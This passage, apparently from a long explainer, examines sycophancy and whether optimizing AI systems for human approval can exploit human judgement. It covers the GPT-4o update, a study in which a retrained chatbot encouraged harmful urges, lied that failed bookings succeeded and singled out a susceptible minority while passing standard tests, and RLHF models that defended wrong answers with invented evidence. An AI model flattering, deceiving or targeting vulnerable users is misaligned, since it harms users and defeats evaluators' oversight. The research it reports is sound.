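Sycophancy also has causes other than training on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of open models. Overall sycophancy rose from the first stage to the last in every family, but some kinds were already common in models that had only learned to predict text. Validation of the user jumped when the models learned from example answers, before any training on preferences.

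### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

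The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If an accuracy check takes 0.15 off the agreeing answer's score in the example above, the model agrees 62% of the time. Halving the check's weight raises this to 78%. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without each change in turn.

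OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which is much the same thing the training had rewarded. Such a test can't reveal an exploit, because an exploit raises those same measures. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it. No one had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

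By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

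Users noticed the flattery within days because it was crude and they could compare the model with the version they had used before. A smaller shift towards agreement, spread over several updates, would have been much harder to notice.

### Finding the susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is trained mainly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on conversations with simulated users. Some users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. Other users asked for a trip to be booked with a tool that always failed. They couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

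In another version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions that hinted they were gullible or dependent, though the result held even when the descriptions omitted those hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model, probably because the test questions contained no such cues.

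Common safeguards did not solve the problem. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking people out of their trips.

Personalizing messages added little in the experiments on political persuasion, where people responded to much the same arguments. Williams and colleagues instead created two groups that rewarded opposite answers, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Their experiment shows that a model can learn in training to pick out a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse.

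### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with real raters. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. It was then trained with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. Its answers became no more accurate, but people with three minutes to check them accepted 70.2% of the wrong ones, up from 46.7% before training. With a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

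However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that the model could not have known the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. When the critics corrected both problems and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

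The original result is still useful evidence about training in which the model can't find the truth and the judge can't check it, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training. A chatbot advising someone about a quarrel is in a somewhat similar position, because it has only that person's account.

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users thought the writer had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a single reply. In another, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of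 what they had done.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict: effect of affirmation | Own conflict: effect of affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the affirming chatbot more, and often called it "objective" or "fair". In a third experiment, some people were told that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The first group trusted the reply less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

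These experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people humbler. It is also unclear whether people would have been better off with no advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that got no advice. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then some talked to a chatbot. When the chatbot had instructions meant to mimic ordinary ChatGPT, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet the conversations narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

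A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations were supportive, left the gap about as wide as it was with no advice. The extra flattery cancelled most of the moderating effect of the chatbot's information but didn't make people more extreme than they would have been without the chatbot. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point" for validation, as a soft drink can be near the best level of sweetness. If so, optimizing models for users' approval would produce only moderate flattery. The preference for affirmation that Cheng and colleagues found is compatible with this, because their participants compared affirmation with disapproval, not with milder affirmation. But a few people may want far more validation than the average user. People may also want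 more of it in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment exercise, because most care more about being right in the quarrel.

### One reader and new text

A chatbot writes new text for one person in reply to what that person just said, whereas a feed mostly ranks posts that other people have written. Someone with a strange theory of physics may find few posts that praise it, but a chatbot can praise that exact theory every few seconds. The conversation is also private, so no stranger will reply that the theory is nonsense.

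Retraining a chatbot takes longer than updating a feed's predictions. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. But a long conversation can act as a faster search for replies that please the user, without any retraining. The user follows up on the replies he likes and ignores the others, and the model continues in that direction. If he is becoming deluded, his beliefs and the model's replies may reinforce each other.

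*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, some through their families, and whose chats showed signs of delusion. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient themselves in 21.2%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

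Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The most absorbed users may also have been the most likely to express it, so this doesn't show that romance kept people talking. The study had no comparison group, so it also can't show whether the chatbots caused the delusions or worsened ones that had already begun.

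Nobody knows how common these spirals are. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news, so they are not a representative sample. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but they give no rate. With a billion weekly users, even one case per million would mean a thousand people.

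### Has sycophancy fallen?

Delusion-linked behavior has fallen sharply in OpenAI's models, though not steadily. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of 18 such users' conversations and had a range of older and newer models write the next reply. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 32.3% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for the later GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. On a separate measure of sycophancy, GPT-5.4 scored about 21%, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo. Other companies' models varied widely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behavior in 64.1% of its replies.

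When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to a conversation, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short safety test would therefore understate the risk. But the models were continuing conversations that had already gone wrong, and might have steered them differently from the start.

Ordinary agreeableness has not declined in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

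The tests measure different things, which partly explains why their results differ. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes tests of whether a model repeats a user's opinion, how soon it gives in to pressure, and how much it flatters the user's self-image. A developer can reduce one of these behaviors without changing the others.

Reducing sycophancy further may make models too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic but also made most of them more likely to fail people who needed empathy. A grieving user and a user with a mistaken theory may both want reassurance, and a model that withholds it from both avoids sycophancy but fails the grieving user.

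## Whether argument space contains exploits

The searches that researchers have tried on people were small, and the large ones ran against programs. What a large search would do to people depends partly on what argument space contains. Writers on the subject often run together three claims about it, which differ greatly in strength:

- (a) Some framings move people regardless of merit.
- (b) For many questions, there are wrong arguments that would convince most careful, informed judges.
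- (c) Such arguments are common enough for a feasible search to find.

Claim (b) is interesting only if it is restricted to wrong arguments that succeed even though the judge could have found the flaw. Forged laboratory results would convince almost any expert who had no way to check them, but the fault would lie in the evidence, not in the expert's judgement.

Because argument space is so large, it is hard to rule out that such arguments exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹²⁰⁰ possible strings of 300 words, and nobody can say much about all of them. But (b) could be true and still not matter if no search would ever find such arguments.

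Suppose an exploit requires ten particular choices of wording or evidence, each from 30 options. That makes about 590 trillion combinations, too many to try blindly. But if each right choice makes the text a little more persuasive by itself, as each feature of the gull chicks' red rod drew a few more pecks, a search can settle the choices one at a time with 300 versions. If each right choice moves average agreement by one point out of 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each version needs about 10,000 readers, or three million in all. Few campaigns could reach that many readers, but a company whose chatbot has a billion users could. Claim (c) therefore depends heavily on whether a text with only some of the right choices is already slightly more persuasive.

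### The comparison with image classifiers

Wei Dai reached his view by considering programs that recognize images. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives a standard example. A program correctly labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. The same program labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence after a change too slight for people to notice. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples.

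Dai had assumed that people have something like software bugs, which cause trouble only in rare cases. The classifiers made him more pessimistic. He came to think that human judgement is probably sound only in a small region of possible inputs, surrounded by many that people judge badly, and that the region's edges are hard to define. AI researcher Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarizes the danger as AI "corrupting" people's values, with more addictive video games as a near-term example and persuasive but wrong moral arguments as a later one.

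This could happen without any ill will, because an AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want might in effect be searching for inputs that fool them. Dai also pointed out that someone who does want to manipulate people can easily measure his success by checking whether they have accepted the view he is promoting. Someone building a defence has to tell manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to measure.

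Geometry shows how the pictures a classifier gets wrong can lie so close to ordinary ones. Suppose a photograph consists of 150,000 numbers, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of them makes the classifier err 1% of the time. Suppose also that the pictures it gets wrong all lie beyond a flat boundary. The boundary must then be 2.33σ from the original photograph, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The random noise typically has a total length of σ√150,000, or about 387σ. A change in exactly the right direction can therefore cause an error while being more than 160 times smaller than random changes that cause one only 1% of the time.

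A reader commenting on *deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples* argued that this result depends on the shape of the region where the program errs. If the program erred only when the noise was unusually large, it would still err 1% of the time, but no small change could fool it. A low error rate on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't determine how small a change can cause an error.

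Another researcher asked Dai what the comparison adds to the familiar fact that people behave badly in some situations, since the problem's details and the available solutions look quite different for people. Dai answered that the comparison should change estimates of how much bad judgement to expect and how hard it would be to avoid.

The evidence from classifiers justifies only part of that change. Text offers far fewer tiny adjustments that a reader would miss, because a word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can often use a classifier's internal workings to calculate which way to change each pixel, but nobody can do this for a brain. Shah added that classifiers fail on images very close to those they learned from, whereas people have managed to reason about subjects far from anything our ancestors met.

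Even so, the comparison shows that a system can be right nearly all the time on ordinary inputs and still fail whenever someone searches for its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems would remain exploitable. Images designed to fool one classifier also often fool classifiers of a different design. Someone could therefore search for exploits using a model that imitates people, then use the results on real people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did in simple games.

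### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI risk, made a related argument about choosing between possible futures. He imagined an evil AI that could only propose future worlds for people to inspect. If they approved of one, it would come about exactly as described. The AI would look for what Armstrong called a siren world, which would pass every check people could think of but contain as much misery as possible wherever they would fail to look.

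He then removed the AI from the story. If an AI could design such a world, that world is already possible, so a search of all possible worlds for the most attractive one would come across it without a deceiver. He thought the search would more probably select a "marketing world", which has no hidden evil but where everything serves to impress the inspector. He noted that people who were actually happy would not spend their days announcing it in case someone was watching.

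A reader replied that the most attractive world might still be the best bet, because attractiveness is the only available evidence of quality and nothing in the argument shows that this world would be worse than a merely acceptable one picked at random. Armstrong answered that effort spent on making a world seem good can't also be spent on making it good. If apples matter but the inspectors count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

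For arguments, this competition is real but limited. In a 300-word leaflet, a sentence that flatters the reader takes the place of a sentence of evidence. But a long conversation has room for both, and an honest writer can be as fluent and friendly as a dishonest one. As a counterpoint, Armstrong mentioned that it may be easier to be happy than to pretend to be. A siren world has to contain both misery and the means of hiding it. Similarly, someone making a false argument has to hide its flaw, whereas a sound argument holds up even if the reader checks every part of it.

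Armstrong proposed searching through fewer possible worlds. A thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren world, but also unlikely to include a good one. He preferred to consider the futures that follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which number about 33 million and have some connection to what people care about. How safe this would be depends on how rare bad worlds are among those futures, and nobody knows how rare their equivalents are among arguments.

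### Convincing arguments in unfamiliar fields

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander describes something close to an exploit in his own reading. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this continued for several more rounds.

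He escaped by reading other unorthodox historians. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these theories had to be wrong and all of them had seemed practically proven, he concluded that in this field, feeling convinced by a theory told him nothing about whether it was true. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

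This follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose he gives a theory a 1% chance of being true before opening such a book. If true theories convince him 80% of the time and false ones 40%, then being convinced should raise that chance only to about 2%. If both kinds convince him equally often, it should stay at 1%.

Being convinced by an argument can be misleading if its author searched for a convincing version. Suppose each version of a false argument has an independent 40% chance of convincing a reader, and the author tries ten versions on that reader. At least one will convince the reader 99.4% of the time. If nobody searches this way for convincing versions of true arguments, being convinced by a book becomes slight evidence against it, and the chance that the book is right falls from 1% to 0.8%.

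Alexander's essay supports (b) only if the word "informed" is removed. He knew little about the ancient Near East, and the archaeologists, who did know about it, rejected Velikovsky. He also says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases outside such fields.

A law student who commented on the essay gave an example in which the people persuaded were better qualified. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in *Buck v. Bell*. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student had been researching the history of eugenics and found that almost everyone involved had legal and scientific arguments that seemed very good. But the court heard little from the other side. Carrie Buck's own lawyer had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilize her, and he called no witnesses at her trial.

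### Objections and replies

Shah objected to Dai that people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know. He expected quick, intuitive judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but not necessarily careful reasoning. People worked out physics, for example, although no hunter-gatherer needed to understand atoms. Dai replied that explicit reasoning may eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to discuss it with, but is often wrong in the short and even medium run. Perhaps only a few people who are unusually good at it ever get there. Shah agreed on balance that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist, but thought the case was less clear than for classifiers.

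Shah's examples of success seem to come mostly from subjects where experience corrects mistakes. A wrong theory of atoms, for example, leads to failed experiments. Reasoning has worked far outside the ancestral environment with the help of this correction, but a wrong argument about the distant effects of a tax could spread for decades before experience corrected it. The record is therefore less reassuring about morality or politics than about engineering.

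Dai himself suggested as another safeguard that intuition and deliberation check each other. If a neat proof leads to a conclusion that feels absurd, people become confused and therefore careful. He doubted that this would withstand a determined search for exploits. Intuition and deliberation can err in the same direction, for instance when someone wants the conclusion to be true, or a person can trust one so strongly that it overrides the other.

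Psychologists have also questioned how separate intuition and deliberation are. Wim De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, criticizes the common assumption that some responses can come only from deliberation. If both can produce the same response, they can presumably make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

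Even two independent checks would only slow a search down. Suppose each one misses 10% of bad arguments. With a single check, someone who tries 29 bad arguments has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. With both, he needs about 300 for the same chance. This protects substantially against a speaker who has to think of each argument himself, but a program can write 300 arguments in minutes. Finding out which ones worked is the greater obstacle.

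Evolution provides a different reason for doubt. People have gained mates, allies and status by persuading one another for as long as they have had language, so natural selection has probably improved their ability to persuade far more than their ability to do, for instance, mathematics. On this view, speakers already use most of the tricks that work, and listeners have had time to adapt to them. It would be surprising if a program quickly found a much better trick.

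*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) offers some support. A language model wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events, in some cases with instructions drawn from the strategies of real misinformation. Those instructions made the claims more believable, but even the most believable ones were less believable than false claims that had actually circulated about the same events. This is what one would expect if human transmission is good at finding believable falsehoods, since the circulating claims had been selected through retelling and the model's had not. However, the judges were simulated people, and no program kept revising the claims in response to their ratings.

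The result also shows a weakness in the objection. If human culture has already found the easy exploits, those exploits may still be working. Selection removes them only when listeners who resist do better than listeners who don't. Even then the defence may be incomplete, as with cuckoo hosts, which can evolve to reject cuckoo eggs and still raise cuckoo chicks. Past listeners also adapted to speakers they could see, who talked at human speed and might have to live with them afterwards, rather than to text that can present a new factual claim every 23 seconds.

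Dai cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases in which people had already exploited other people's judgement on a large scale. Such cases show that people can profoundly change someone's beliefs, but not that they can do it with text alone. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as talk, and most cults separate members from anyone who might disagree. Argument also played little part when Daryl Davis, a Black musician, got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it, largely by befriending them.

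Arguments also differ from candy because someone can answer them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a single AI adviser with two AI debaters arguing opposite sides, and found that debate helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. The people judging couldn't look at the underlying studies, so the help must have come from the arguments. If a capable opponent can reply, an exploit would have to survive the rebuttal, and presumably far fewer would.

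But a misleading argument can still influence people who also see a rebuttal. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an AI system that classifies claims as true or false and explains its verdict. When the system was right, its explanations worked about as well as those of professional fact-checkers. When it wrongly classified a false claim as true, people became more likely to believe and share the claim. A correct fact-check shown alongside the wrong explanation helped, but the explanation partly offset its effect. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests why this happens. A reader who can't judge the subject will tend to side with whoever spoke last, and the number of rounds of rebuttal is arbitrary. Many arguments are also never rebutted, for example in a private conversation with a chatbot.

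The last objection is that audiences differ. An argument that exploits one person's weakness may have no effect on another, which is a problem for (b), since (b) requires most judges to fall for the same argument. But personalizing messages adds little to political persuasion, which suggests that much the same things persuade most people. If so, a search can pool its results from millions of readers instead of starting again with each one.

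Where audiences differ, a search could exploit the difference. In Scott Alexander's short story *Sort by Controversial*, programmers train a network to predict which online posts will be controversial, and test it on an archive of 1.7 billion comments. The network learns to write statements that seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. The story gave the internet the term "scissors statement", which LessWrong's *scissors statements* defines as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreements. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduces, one such statement about the design of the programmers' own software splits them into two pairs, each sure that the other has misunderstood a perfectly clear question.

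The story illustrates how much depends on the measure being optimized, though as fiction it isn't evidence that such sentences exist. A search that rewards agreement has to find something that persuades nearly everyone, but one that rewards conflict needs to persuade only half of its readers. A feed that ranks posts by engagement, and counts angry replies as engagement, is closer to a search that rewards conflict.

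### Arguments beside food, gambling and feeds

The five questions from the beginning show where arguments resemble the human precedents and where they don't.

| Question | Engineered food | Slot machines | Ranked feeds | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the searcher measure? | Taste ratings and sales | Time spent playing | Clicks, replies, shares, viewing time | Stated agreement, approval, sometimes votes or donations |
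| How fast does feedback arrive? | Days for a taste test | Continuously, from loyalty cards | At once | Minutes from people, less from simulated readers; perhaps never on whether the conclusion was true |
| How freely can the inputs vary? | Sugar, fat, salt and texture vary almost separately | Everything except the house's long-run share | Mostly limited to posts that people have written | Wording is nearly free, but a change can break the reasoning |
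| Who is harmed? | Customers, usually decades later | Mainly a minority of heavy players | Users, and others through politics | The person convinced, or other people if he decides for them |
| What resistance develops? | Boredom, diets, appetite drugs | Empty wallets, bans, legal limits | Complaints, new ranking weights, lawsuits | Knowledge, rebuttals, looking things up, forgetting |

Arguments seem more vulnerable to optimization than food because new versions cost less to test. A confectioner has to make and serve each new recipe, while a program can write another version of an argument for almost nothing and try it on a simulated reader. But arguments are better protected than food in one way, because readers can check them.

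The row on measurement matters most for (b). Food companies measured liking, and people did come to like and buy the food. Slot machine designers measured time on the machine, and players did spend longer on it. By contrast, most searches for persuasive messages have measured the ratings people give on a slider minutes after reading. If people move the slider easily and then forget, the search may only be getting better at changing slider ratings. A search that rewarded conviction a year later would match the precedents more closely, but each round would take a year.

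### What the evidence supports

The evidence supports (a) well. Repeating a claim, adding irrelevant neuroscience, and describing outcomes in terms of people who "die" rather than people "saved" shift average judgements without making the argument any better. These effects are mostly modest, and they often shrink once people hear the other side.

The evidence for (b) is much thinner. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students accepted most of the false answers that a language model argued for, which supports a version of (b) for uninformed judges. The doctors who bled pneumonia patients were better informed, but they lacked the statistics that would have corrected them, so it isn't clear that a more careful doctor of the time would have done better. No experiment has shown most experts accepting an optimized falsehood in their own field when they had the means and the time to check it.

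Claim (c) cannot be more certain than (b) for the same judges. Claim (c) looks true for simulated judges, since ordinary training was enough to make the Old Bailey prosecutor win nearly every case before its simulated juror. For people, searches so far have found messages somewhat more persuasive than average, but few signs of a rare text that is far more persuasive than the rest. This is weak evidence against (c), because the searches were small and most started from messages that people had already thought of.

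There is no good reason yet to believe that a program could persuade most engineers or most doctors of a plain error on a professional question they could check. But there is a serious possibility that it could mislead someone judging an unfamiliar subject alone and in a hurry.

### An experiment on claim (b)

A direct test would give experts optimized arguments for known falsehoods and time to check them. The hardest part is being sure enough that the claims are false. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging whether claims in news reports were factual agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had marked true but an AI judge had flagged as false, and found that 60% were false or open to real doubt. One of these was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired,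 when some remained. If experts disagree and make mistakes that often when nobody is trying to mislead them, the test can't rely on their opinion to establish which claims are false.

Better material would be mathematical statements whose truth a computer has checked, and unpublished experimental results that several laboratories have replicated. Mathematicians could then judge the statements and biologists could predict the results, each in their own specialty. The organizers would choose questions that experts usually get right unaided but not instantly. They would pay for correct answers and give the experts a week, with access to libraries and colleagues.

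The search would come first. Researchers would have one group of experts rate many arguments, train a program to imitate their ratings, and use it to select the most convincing arguments from thousands of candidates. They would select arguments for true answers in exactly the same way. New experts, whose ratings had played no part in the search, would then see one of the following for each question:

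1. No argument.
2. An ordinary argument for the false answer.
3. An optimized argument for the false answer.
4. An optimized argument for the true answer.
5. An optimized argument for the false answer, with a rebuttal by a capable opponent.
6. A control text that sounds like an argument but offers no relevant support.

The control matters because the mere presence of an explanation may sway people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations misled AI judges even when the judges could see the image. The controls were generic explanations and explanations taken from a different question in the same field. Both controls would work just as well in tests of human experts.

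The experts should not be able to guess from an argument's source whether its conclusion is true. To study trust, Jones and colleagues gave some participants an assistant that had been unhelpful in earlier conversations. They noted that people might learn to treat a consistently unhelpful assistant as a cue and stop evaluating what it said. Each expert should therefore see true and false conclusions in random order. The arguments should also contain only factual claims that the experts could check within the week, so that accepting a false conclusion would reflect poor judgement rather than fabricated evidence.

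If claim (b) is true, more than half of the experts will still accept the false answer at the end of the week on many of the questions. If 30% accept it after reading an ordinary argument, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 90 judgements in each condition, or 540 in all, which 180 experts could supply by judging three questions each. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because judgements of the same question tend to be similar. Showing that the effect holds for many questions, and not just on average, would take several times as many experts.

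Repeating the selection with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates would also test (c). If optimized arguments for the truth gained more from each increase than optimized arguments for falsehoods, a stronger search would be helping the experts. If the arguments for falsehoods overtook those for the truth, the researchers would have found exploits and know roughly how large a search it takes to reach them. If neither gained much, the imitation of the experts might be poor, which the researchers could check by comparing its predictions with the new experts' ratings.

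The experiment raises an ethical problem, though a manageable one. The misinformation playbook study used simulated judges partly because its researchers thought it inappropriate to show people so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods. Volunteers who know that some of the arguments are false, and who learn the right answers afterwards, are better off than readers of a real campaign. The warning would make them more suspicious than usual, so a positive result would be more striking, and a negative one would be weaker evidence about experts who had no warning.

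Experiments that withhold known answers from judges could not test moral questions, which were central to Dai's worry. One reader asked him how a person's values could be mistaken if the values themselves are the standard. Dai answered that philosophical reasoning might show some values to be more arbitrary than others. He also suggested that many ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples, by appealing to the part of the mind that judges whether a gift is helping. Researchers can test that example by measuring what a charity achieves, but they have no known answer to the question of which outcomes are worth wanting.

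## Whether people can notice and undo an exploit

Someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits may regret it an hour later, because eating them hasn't changed his views about his health. But if a bad argument convinces him, he judges it by the belief it gave him. While he still thinks the conclusion is true, he has no reason to regret hearing the argument.

This contrast is easy to overstate, because one argument seldom changes everything a person believes. He may still notice that the new belief clashes with something else he knows. Arguments that change whom he trusts or what he values would be the hardest to notice and undo, because he would rely on that trust and those values to check them.

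### Regret over products

Economists can measure regret by what people will pay to restrict themselves. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which some American adults could set daily time limits on their social media apps, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of this group used them, and the group's overall use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the option of setting limits for three more weeks. Someone who pays to limit tomorrow's use presumably expects to want more tomorrow than they now think is good for them. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, so an ordinary phone setting would probably have had less effect.

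Other people in the same experiment earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. They cut 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. A habit of overuse can therefore weaken, though most of this reduction disappeared.

Some regret has little to do with self-control. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later offer them a random amount of real money, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it. A student who exaggerated his price could therefore miss a deal he wanted.

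| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if the researchers also asked other students to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Payment they would make to switch it off for all participants on campus | $24 | $6 |

Many users would therefore pay to get rid of a product they would not give up alone. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. An earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), points out that fully rational people with perfect self-control could fall into this trap. So wishing that TikTok did not exist is weak evidence that TikTok exploits anyone's responses. But it does show that people can use a product for hours a day and still judge it harshly.

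Gamblers can act on such a judgement by signing up to a self-exclusion scheme, which bars them from betting for a period they choose. In July 2026, Gamstop (2026), which runs the British scheme for online gambling, reported 614,738 people on its register, more than half of them for the maximum of five years. Registrations typically fell while England were playing in the World Cup and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day, so gamblers seem to sign up once the excitement has passed.

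Signing up for self-exclusion doesn't always stop people from gambling. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Nine percent had used the national self-exclusion scheme, and 49% of those had gambled during their exclusion, mostly at online casinos. These gamblers had noticed the problem but still struggled to undo it. With false beliefs, people seem to have more trouble noticing the problem than undoing it.

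### Misled people seldom notice, but corrections often work

The best evidence on whether people notice comes from experiments in which a language model argued for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. In the first, Costello and colleagues asked people to rate the model's arguments from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.11 when the model had argued for the theory and 3.84 when it had argued against it. The misled group also reported learning more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. Both groups found the model about equally unbiased. People had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading model may have scored better simply because it agreed with them. Still, these ratings give no sign that people in general had noticed the deception.

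The misled group then had a second conversation, which disclosed the AI's deception and rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but when the AI argued against the theory from the outset, belief ended 12.1 points below where it had started. The deception may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have been weaker because it addressed only the false claims and not the whole theory.

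A claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been retracted, which psychologists have studied for decades as the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that the liquids were not the cause. When researchers ask what could have caused explosions during the fire, people still tend to mention the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that a correction usually reduces reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, this happens even to people who remember the correction. One likely reason is that the correction leaves the explosions unexplained,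 and people prefer a discredited explanation to none. However, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, found only mixed evidence that retracted claims continue to affect impressions of a person.

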